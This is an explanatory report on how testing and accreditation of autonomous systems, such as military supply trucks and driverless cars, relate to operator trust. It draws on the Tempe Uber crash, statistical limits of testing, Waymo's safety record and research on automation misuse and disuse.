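# Operator trust and understanding of autonomous systems: what assurance needs beyond test and accreditation

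## What do accreditation, trust and understanding mean for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions in situations its designers did not script individually. Examples include driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft and some weapons. Before people use such a machine, engineers test it and officials approve it for a stated use. Its operator, the person who then directs it, supervises it or works beside it, is seldom one of those officials. The operator has to judge, sometimes within seconds, whether to leave the machine alone, overrule it or switch it off. Researchers who study operator trust examine what operators base that judgement on, and how much testing and official approval help them make it.

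Ordinary automation, such as a lift, runs through responses that its designers fixed in advance, whereas an autonomous system can respond to events that nobody anticipated. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a beginner's guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), says this makes an autonomous system valuable but also hard to approve, because nobody can list beforehand everything it will do.

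### A supply truck and its operator

One example of an autonomous system is an uncrewed truck that carries supplies between two bases while one operator follows it from a control room. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025 for teams that test military machines, uses a very similar vehicle as an illustration. The guidebook offers advice and best practice rather than directives. It divides an autonomous system's work into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

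Suppose the truck comes to roadworks. Its cameras and other sensors turn the scene into digital signals, whose quality depends on the light, the weather and each sensor's calibration (observe). Software compares those signals with a stored map and the mission settings, and classifies an orange shape as a worker holding a sign (orient). That software may use machine learning, meaning it learned patterns from example data rather than following rules somebody wrote. Planning software then ranks the options, such as driving on, slowing down or pulling over (decide), and sends commands to the brakes and steering (act). In the Pentagon's version, the truck pulls over and signals the control room, the operator steers it through the single open lane, and the truck then continues by itself.

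An error early in this chain affects the later stages. If a badly calibrated camera places the worker half a metre too far to the left, the planner will choose a path based on that wrong position, and the brakes and steering will follow it exactly.

The operator's role changes during the journey, and the Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of it. With a human *in the loop*, the machine makes a recommendation and a person must approve or reject it. A human *on the loop* monitors a machine that acts by itself, and steps in only when something looks wrong. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine runs without any oversight. The truck could pass through all three in one afternoon, with the operator on the loop along a clear road, out of the loop in a valley where the radio link drops, and in the loop at the roadworks. Each level requires a different judgement. In the loop, the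 operator assesses a proposal already on the screen, while on the loop, the operator must first notice that there is something to assess. Out of the loop, the only human judgement is the decision, made before departure, to send the truck down that road. Hand-overs also matter, and the guidebook advises testers to check what happens when the machine relies on a human to intervene and nobody does.

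### What the officials sign

In Dstl's usage, a test checks one specific function against a pass or fail criterion, such as whether the truck stops within a set distance. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use into an overall judgement. This work has to cover both verification, which compares the machine with its specification ("did we build the thing right?"), and validation, which compares it with what its users need ("did we build the right thing?"). A truck that halts for every object taller than 20 centimetres, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if the supply route runs through long grass, because it will keep stopping. Both are harder for autonomous systems, because designers intend them for uncertain surroundings and so tend to write vague or ambiguous requirements.

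No army can drive the truck through every storm and ambush it may meet, so testers do much of their work in simulation, and they must check the simulation too. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that oversees realistic testing of US weapons and equipment, explains this with a model that should add two numbers. In verification, testers check whether the model adds them, and in validation, they check whether the sum is right.

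Accreditation comes last, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), also known as Instruction 5000.61, defines it as "the official certification" that a model or simulation "is acceptable for use for a specific purpose". Under the instruction, a "specific intended use" is a detailed statement of the class of problem the user wants to solve, how the user will apply the model, and the kind of output it will give. Validation also depends on that statement, because it measures how accurately the model represents the real world from the perspective of the intended use. So if officials accredited a simulation of the truck for estimating stopping distances on dry gravel, that accreditation does not make it acceptable as evidence about snow, or about how the truck behaves in a convoy. DOT&E requires a new round of verification,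 validation and accreditation before the simulation is used for either purpose, though records from the earlier round may shorten the work.

Strictly, this definition covers models and simulations only. The idea extends easily to a component or a whole vehicle: an official decides that the thing is acceptable for a stated use, under stated operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, tasks and threats for which somebody claims a level of performance. Several different officials make these decisions. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) assigns the accreditation of models, and *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), from the same department, sets out the steps for whole systems. For the truck, the main decisions fall out roughly like this:

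| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the simulation represent the forces in it accurately? | The Defense Intelligence Agency for foreign forces; each military department for its own |
| Is the simulation acceptable for use in operational testing? | The operational test agency |
| Is the truck ready for operational testing? | The military department, through a readiness review |
| Does the truck work in realistic conditions? | The operational test agency, which runs the trials; DOT&E also reports independently on programmes under its oversight |
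| Does the programme go ahead? | The milestone decision authority, the official responsible for the purchase, who considers the test reports |

(Autonomous weapons also need senior review under a separate order, Directive 3000.09.)

Operational tests must use trained operators in representative conditions. For machines that use AI or act autonomously, a companion manual, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), tells testers to evaluate the human-machine team as well as the AI model and the complete system. But the operators in the trial represent all the others, and nobody in the table signs anything about the particular person who will supervise the truck next winter.

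### Trust, reliance and understanding

Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help them reach their goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is how the person acts, including whether they accept the system's action, override it or switch it off. People usually rely more on systems they trust, but not always. An operator with three other vehicles to watch may let an autonomous truck drive without intervening, even if they don't trust it. Orders may also require an operator to approve every turn, even if they trust the truck completely.

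Trustworthiness is how dependably the system does what it should and avoids what it should not. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense treats trust as a human attribute that varies with experience, training and personality, and trustworthiness as a system attribute that testers can measure more objectively. The guidebook's list of what a trustworthy system needs starts with effective performance, followed by safety, security and reliability. The list also requires that people can understand the system, that the system reports problems it cannot handle, and that humans can take control when the other qualities fail.

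The aim is for trust to be *calibrated*, meaning high where the system performs well and low where it performs badly. An operator who lets the truck drive on when it has misclassified a ditch as a track is over-relying on it. Taking the controls while the truck is braking correctly is under-reliance, and may cause the accident the operator feared.

Understanding here means being able to predict what the system will do, and where it will fail, well enough to act on the prediction. An example from the guidebook shows how this differs from trust. A machine-learning component that seems to recognise stop signs may in fact respond to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. An operator who has watched the truck halt at fifty stop signs has good reason to trust it at the next one, but will not know why it halts beside a red tarpaulin or that it might not stop for a faded sign. The operator could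 predict both by knowing that the truck stops for red, without reading any code.

### Can designers build trust in?

A more demanding account of trustworthiness comes from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

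1. If people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. If people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

The third condition rules out machines that would work well only if their users behaved in ways real people don't. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at that kind of monitoring, so the car is untrustworthy however good its software is. He also cites computer systems that help doctors read medical images. In controlled experiments these systems improved doctors' ability to identify cancers, but in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently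 when they know they are in an experiment. These systems are advisory tools and very different from a truck, so the case supports Tate only by analogy. But operational tests could have the same problem, because operators on a test range also know they are being watched.

Tate and the guidebook differ somewhat here. If trustworthiness belongs to the system, the truck either has it under given conditions or lacks it. Tate's definition makes it depend on the intended users as well, so a change of intended users could make an unchanged truck untrustworthy. The guidebook partly accounts for users by calling for systems that people can understand. But it leaves military leaders to manage differences between individuals through education and training, and does not cover how to improve them.

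Tate's main argument is that developers cannot "build in" any important kind of trust. Executives at GE Digital and Booz Allen Hamilton and researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have used the phrase, usually referring to features that make a system more transparent, explainable or reliable. One reason Tate disagrees is that several parties have to trust the machine and they need different things. The commander who may deploy the truck needs *assurance*, Tate's word for enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Tate would supply this through an assurance case, a written argument backed by evidence. The operator needs to rely on the truck appropriately, which depends on the interface, training and familiarity as well as on test results. The public may want something else, which would not interest a regulator.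 When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it let people know that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight.

The other reason is that an operator's trust changes over time with what they see the machine do, with growing familiarity, and with influences from outside the relationship. Tate knows of no method for designing trust into a system before people use it. Finding the way of working and the kinds of transparency that lead people to trust a system appropriately will often take a lot of trial and error with those people. Designers still have to build the division of work between human and machine into the hardware and software early, and Tate doubts that later changes to training or screens can generally make up for a poor choice.

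This disagreement is partly about words. Tate accepts that two of the engineers he criticises mean building machines that *deserve* trust, which designers can attempt. His claim that no method exists applies to 2021, and experiments could overturn it. A display that reliably brought new operators to calibrated trust would be strong evidence against it. The point about sequence is harder to dispute, because a truck can leave the factory tested, approved and dependable before its operator has formed any view of it.

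### Two gaps

Approval therefore leaves two matters open. The first is incomplete knowledge of the system. Officials approve models, components and vehicles for stated uses, but the truck will sooner or later meet a combination of road, weather and enemy that those uses did not cover. Good test results for the parts also do not establish how the whole system will behave. The Department of Defense lists failure of an integrated system "despite 'fully functioning' components" among the risks of inadequate testing, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with performance in operation.

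The other gap concerns the operator. Even if the testers had closed the first gap and knew exactly where the truck performs well and where it does not, that knowledge would be in a report written for the officials deciding whether to buy and deploy it. An operator in the control room who sees the truck slow down for no visible reason would still need a way to tell whether this is one of the places where it performs well.

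## What does accrediting a component leave unknown about the whole system?

Suppose the supply truck's detector, the software that finds people in each camera frame, has passed its tests with a miss rate of 1%. The planner has also passed. It works when the detector misses a person in one frame or two consecutive frames, and fails only when the misses reach three in a row. An official can't calculate how often the pair will fail from these results, because neither test measured whether misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

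### Three missed frames

If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose the detector finds everybody in clear air and nobody in fog, and fog covers 1% of the truck's driving. The detector's score is the same, but its misses now come in consecutive frames, so the chance of three in a row is about one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times higher.

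The chance of three misses in a row is the chance of the first, times the chance of a second given the first, times the chance of a third given the first two. A test that counts misses measures only the first of these. The other two can matter even when they aren't extreme. If half of all misses are followed immediately by another, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400.

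The timing of failures also depends on what causes the misses. At ten frames a second, independent misses would produce a three-frame gap about once in every 28 hours that a person is in view. If fog causes the misses, the truck could run for weeks without a gap and then miss everybody on the road for a whole morning. If the testers had worked on a dry desert range, they would have measured a miss rate close to zero instead of 1%.

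Adding a second camera may not help much. Two cameras that each miss 1% of frames would both miss the same frame only once in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but the same fog could blind both. A similar problem arises across a fleet. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment. Ten copies of one detector might all overlook a pedestrian whom at least one of ten human drivers in a convoy would probably notice.

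### Assumptions between the parts

The planner in this example relies on the detector rarely missing three times in a row, an assumption its designers may never have written down. Such assumptions are common wherever one part passes information to another. For instance, the detector might report where a person was when the camera took the picture, while the planner treats the report as the person's current position. If processing takes 0.2 seconds and the truck is moving at 15 metres per second, the planner overestimates the distance to the person by three metres. The truck then stops too late, even though each part meets its own specification.

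One remedy is for engineers to write a *contract* for each part, stating what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. For the truck, two of the contracts might read:

- Detector: assuming visibility of at least 200 metres, it never misses a person within 60 metres for more than two frames in a row.
- Planner: assuming the detector never misses a person for more than two frames in a row, and that the person is first in view at 60 metres, the truck stops in time.

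The engineers then check that the detector's guarantee covers what the planner assumes. It does, but only in visibility of 200 metres or more. When they join the parts, that condition becomes an assumption of the whole truck, and somebody has to make sure it holds, whether by fitting a visibility sensor or by telling the operator not to send the truck out in fog.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a set of contracts fits together. But contracts cover only the assumptions that somebody thought to state, and the detector's guarantee is hard to support if the detector was trained on examples. "Never more than two frames" is a much stronger claim than "99% of frames", and it wasn't checked in the component test.

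Some behaviour also appears only when the parts run together. Testers often check a detector on recorded video, where its output can't affect the next frame. On the road, a detection makes the truck brake, which tips its nose down and shifts the camera's view. Interactions between machines can also produce new behaviour. Two trucks that meet at a narrow bridge could both wait indefinitely if each gives way to the other, even though giving way is a sensible rule for either one. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) calls such effects emergent behaviour and recommends that testers look for them in live exercises as well as in simulation.

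### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. For most of the remaining time, the software tracked her position without determining which way she was moving.

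| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
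| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The table shows a failure in the interaction between the classifier and the prediction software. The prediction software estimated where an object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and started again. A few seconds of steady walking from left to right would have been enough to project her path into the car's lane, but the software kept deleting that record. In contract terms, the prediction software assumed stable classifications, which the classifier did not guarantee. The designers also had not included crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

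With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the car could avoid the woman only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set for automatic braking, though the car could manage about 9. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. When the pause ended, braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard in such cases just to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

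The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons, both about interfaces. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which commands to follow if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so those figures may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo, which either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

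The design treated the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

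The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and investigators found no mechanical defect that contributed to the crash. To a large extent, the software did what its designers had specified, but they had not allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-road. Uber had trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

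The crash shows how little one could have learned about the car from a list of its working parts. It can't show that a formal accreditation failed, because the car was experimental and Arizona required no application or approval before Uber tested it with an operator aboard. Several of Uber's later repairs were to the connections between parts. Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed which braking system should take priority in which circumstances. Uber also removed the one-second pause. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

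### How much does a clean record prove?

One option is to test the assembled system without examining how its parts fit together, and to infer that the interfaces work if the truck drives well for long enough. The rarer failures have to be, the longer the test must run.

Say each trial has the same small chance *p* of failure, and that one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising. The usual convention counts a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so they solve:

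(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 95% confidence, then, zero failures in *n* trials shows that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the truck stops for a dummy 300 times out of 300, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. (It could also be zero. The rule gives only an upper limit.)

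Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's fleet had driven the same 11-mile route about 50,000 times, and the incidents in the company's records do not include hitting a pedestrian. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such collisions at 3/50,000, or one pedestrian struck in roughly 17,000 runs. That limit is optimistic because it treats all 50,000 runs as trials of the same software.

Deaths are much rarer than that in ordinary driving, so proving a low death rate takes correspondingly longer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need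 about 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case. One death along the way raises the requirement to around 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, to measure the death rate to within 20% rather than just set an upper limit on it. Injuries are more frequent, which makes them much easier to study. Around 4 million miles without one would match the human rate of reported injuries. Carmakers seldom meet this difficulty with ordinary parts, Kalra and Paddock explain, because a part such as an airbag is fairly simple, and engineers can define the conditions it will face and recreate them in a laboratory.

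Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had made a similar argument about life-critical aircraft software in 1993. Designers of such systems often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, that takes three billion hours of faultless testing, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also considered a popular workaround in which separate teams write several versions of the program and the versions vote on each output. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny number, but as with the fog problem, the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. Confirming independence at such low rates would take an equally impractical amount of testing.

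### Systems and missions that change

These calculations rest on assumptions that are easy to miss. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who agrees with RAND's conclusion. He notes that it assumes the system and the way people use it will stay the same, and that accident-free miles are the only evidence available.

Autonomous systems rarely stay the same for 275 million miles. Developers update the software, and strictly speaking each update creates a new system with no record. Most updates are probably harmless, but that has to be judged from the change itself, because the earlier miles were driven without it. A retrained detector could lower a truck's overall miss rate from 1% to 0.8% by doing better in sunshine, yet do worse at dusk.

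A new mission can have the same effect even if nobody changes the code. If the army starts using the supply truck to evacuate casualties, it may have to limit how sharply the truck brakes, and stopping distances that were safe when the truck carried food may no longer be safe. An enemy can also change the conditions deliberately, by finding things that cause the truck to make errors and putting them on the road.

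Even with a fixed design and a fixed mission, a system can face too many situations to test them all. Nine conditions, such as light, rain, dust, slope and load, with ten settings each, make a billion combinations, and twelve conditions make a trillion. At one simulated run per second, a trillion runs would take almost 32,000 years. This count leaves out the machine's internal state, such as what its sensors recorded a moment ago. Sparrow and colleagues include memory contents and possible courses of action in their account, and conclude that testers can't try even a representative sample. To draw such a sample, testers would need to know how often each situation will arise, and for an autonomous system they usually don't.

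Engineers have always tested a few cases and inferred the rest, so incomplete coverage isn't necessarily a problem. If a truck stops within 20 metres at 30 mph and within 50 metres at 50 mph, nobody worries much about 40 mph, because the physics of braking lets us estimate the distance. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, point out that we also expect an 18-year-old to walk on sand, snow and asphalt without being tested on each, because we are confident that the person has a general method of walking. They argue that we need evidence before we can have the same confidence in a machine.

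That evidence is hardest to get from a black box, a component whose inputs and outputs testers can observe but whose inner workings they can't follow. A learned detector may recognise a worker in two photographs and miss the same worker in a third that looks, to a person, halfway between them. Without knowing what the detector responds to, testers have no equivalent of the physics of braking. The Department of Defense lists unknown performance in untested scenarios as a consequence of black-box components. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions have also turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for the people testing them. They want testers to have rights to the decision software, and to build and validate a model of what causes a system's decisions, which could support predictions about untested cases.

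These problems do not affect every machine with some autonomy equally. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, which make their own decisions but can be tested perfectly well by ordinary methods because they compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. Testing gets harder as designers add sensors and let the software control more of the machine's actions.

### Other kinds of evidence

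Strigini's remaining assumption, that accident-free miles are the only evidence, is the easiest for testers to avoid. Kalra and Paddock saw their figures as a reason to develop other methods, and testers now have several.

Simulation can supply millions of runs cheaply, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people, but the 3/*n* rule then applies only to the simulated world. If the simulated fog is too thin, a billion runs without a failure will all contain the same mistake, which is another case of failures with a shared cause. Testers can limit this risk by repeating selected cases physically, much as Thatcham's dummy gave independent support to Volvo's simulation. Simulation is probably most useful for finding failures. A simulated crash that testers can reproduce on a track is informative even if nobody knows how often it would happen.

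Designed experiments make better use of a limited number of trials. Instead of trying a trillion combinations, testers can choose a few hundred in which every pair of settings from different conditions appears at least once. These trials will expose a fault that needs only rain and darkness, but could miss one that also needs a reflective sign and a half-empty truck. How reassuring this is depends on whether failures usually have simple causes. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that they do in complex autonomous systems, whose responses can change abruptly with small changes in input. They conclude that designed experiments can't guarantee adequate coverage of these systems, though such experiments are still much better than haphazard testing.

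Bayesian methods combine new test results with what testers already had reason to believe. Suppose that design analysis, simulation and experience with an earlier version together justify as much confidence as 200 million miles without a death. In the simplest version of the mathematics, the testers add the miles together, so another 75 million would bring them to the same limit as RAND's 275 million. This greatly reduces the testing needed, and is reasonable if the starting figure is sound. But somebody has to defend the 200 million, and much of that defence will concern whether evidence about the old version, or the simulated one, applies to the truck now on the road. If it doesn't, the calculation will give the testers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

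### Waymo's record and the freeway restriction

Pessimism about testing whole systems may be best answered by the fact that one company has now driven enough miles to test one. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% lower, or about 840 fewer crashes. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

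These results are strong. Waymo uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, publishes the underlying data, and adjusts the human benchmark to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison is still somewhat uncertain because the injury benchmark includes an estimated correction for unreported crashes and Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller benefit, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Across about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but a higher rate than humans in Austin. The two analyses cover different years and count different kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict. Either way, only a very large error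 would erase the overall advantage.

Waymo's total is also close to RAND's 275 million miles, though this is partly a coincidence. RAND's figure is for miles that an unchanged system drives without a death, whereas Waymo approves successive software releases and its published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. The record therefore provides considerable evidence about injuries and less about deaths, as Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic implies.

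Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so comparisons with it reveal little about freeway driving. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, where highway patrol officers hold vehicles back. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered it, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

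The restriction is consistent with the safety record, because average performance can be excellent while performance in one uncommon situation is poor. Crash counts also measure this fault poorly, since a car that enters a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to them, however close it came to the workers. One would expect cars that share a design to make the same mistake at the same closure, as these three did, although the news reports don't establish the cause.

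The history of the fault matters more than the single incident. Similar incursions had occurred on 18 May, and Waymo had already operated under restrictions and made corrections before the cars entered the Burlingame closure. Somebody had judged those corrections good enough for a return to the freeway. The DMV has now said that the restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. More miles on city streets will not do that, because the missing evidence concerns freeway roadworks. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV has narrowed the use it approves by adding a limit on where the cars may drive to Waymo's existing permit.

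## Why do operators trust a tested system too much or too little?

Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance *misuse* and neglect or underuse *disuse*. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, gives examples of both. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

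Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with it, so the operator's job consists of the tasks that were not automated. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

### How trust forms

Lee and See put several steps between trust and reliance. What operators believe about a machine shapes their attitude to it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and they act on the intention if circumstances allow. The beliefs come from three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose:

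- *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record. The supply truck's operator has watched it stop correctly fifty times.
- *Process* is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation. The operator knows that the truck finds people with cameras, and so expects trouble in fog.
- *Purpose* is why the designers built the machine, and whether the present job is one they had in mind. The operator knows that they built the truck for roads, and hesitates to send it along a riverbed.

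People also reason from one kind of information to another. An operator who knows the truck's process can predict its performance in fog without having seen it there, which an operator who knows only its record can't do. Trust that rests on one kind of information also tends to be fragile. If fifty good stops are all the operator has to go on, one bad stop is hard to interpret, and trust may collapse even if the cause was trivial. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes a bias that makes this worse, the *perfect automation schema*, in which people expect near-perfect performance from a machine and are very unwilling to forgive its errors.

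Trust can match a machine's abilities on average and still mislead the operator. Suppose the truck makes the right choice in 99% of encounters on clear days but only 70% in fog, and fog is rare. An operator who expects it to be right 98% of the time in all weather has a good overall estimate but badly overestimates the truck in fog. Lee and See would say that this operator's trust has good calibration but poor *resolution*, because it barely changes when the truck's ability changes a lot. They also want trust to have *specificity*, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments. The operator might trust the brakes completely but hardly trust the truck to read hand signals, and might trust the whole vehicle less when the weather worsens.

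### What an operator can learn from a certificate

Accreditation supplies little of this information. An official reduces many test results on performance to one verdict, so the operator learns that the truck is good enough overall but not where it is weaker. The verdict contains nothing about process. A certificate should help most with purpose, because officials accredit a system for a stated use, but they write that statement for other officials, and a crew can lose sight of it over the years.

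Knowing that somebody competent approved a machine can alone affect how much people trust it. Lee and See note that we trust engineers we have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job. In armed forces, approval may also come as an order. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who work in or with UK defence and security. One, with 23 years in the air force, described trust through the chain of command as "I trust something because I'm told to". More junior people, mostly in land forces, tended to talk about trust in this unconditional way, while pilots tended to trust a system only if they could control it themselves. Ten interviews can't show how common either attitude is, but trust based on the chain of command won't necessarily match how well the machine performs.

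An experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point comes close to isolating the effect of telling people about testing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets to decide, within 7 or 10 seconds, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. For some recommendations, they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training on the task, and for others that testing and training were still under way. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been tested and 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. The description of the testing had no real effect on a comparison group of 702 members of the public of similar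 age and education, who changed their answers in 11.7% of cases when the adviser had been tested and 11.4% when testing was still under way.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in ordinary life. But the experimenters decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the "extensively tested" label the cadets were responding to had no bearing on whether the adviser was right. The cadets were much better at the task, too. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance, so the cadets had more reason to keep their first answers. The two surveys were also three years apart.

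When they have the chance, experienced operators seem to adjust their trust as they work. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of UK air traffic control, draws on observation of controllers at work and interviews with trainees and practising controllers. Their trust varied with the local situation, and they kept adjusting it based on experience they accumulated and shared with colleagues. The study calls these variations "trust contours", in contrast to a single verdict of trusted or untrusted, which is what a certificate provides.

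### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Operators who start with too much trust in a dependable machine are unlikely to correct it by watching the machine, because they rarely see it fail. If the truck makes a serious mistake on one stretch of road in a thousand, an operator who checks every stretch will find nothing wrong 999 times. Each uneventful check makes the next one seem less necessary, and skipping it usually has no visible consequence.

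Hawley worked on the US Army's air defence systems as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, and his *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how monitoring an automated system affects its operators. Staying alert for long periods when nothing happens is hard mental work, and people are bad at it. Automation may make it harder by giving operators less to do and more indicators to watch. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and need time to work out what is happening before they can act. Over months, they also lose the skills they would need to take over. The operator in the Tempe crash, who was watching a television show, is an extreme example of this common lapse in attention.

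People can therefore monitor a machine less well when it is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. These errors should not be blamed on trusting personalities. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, which they think deserves more research.

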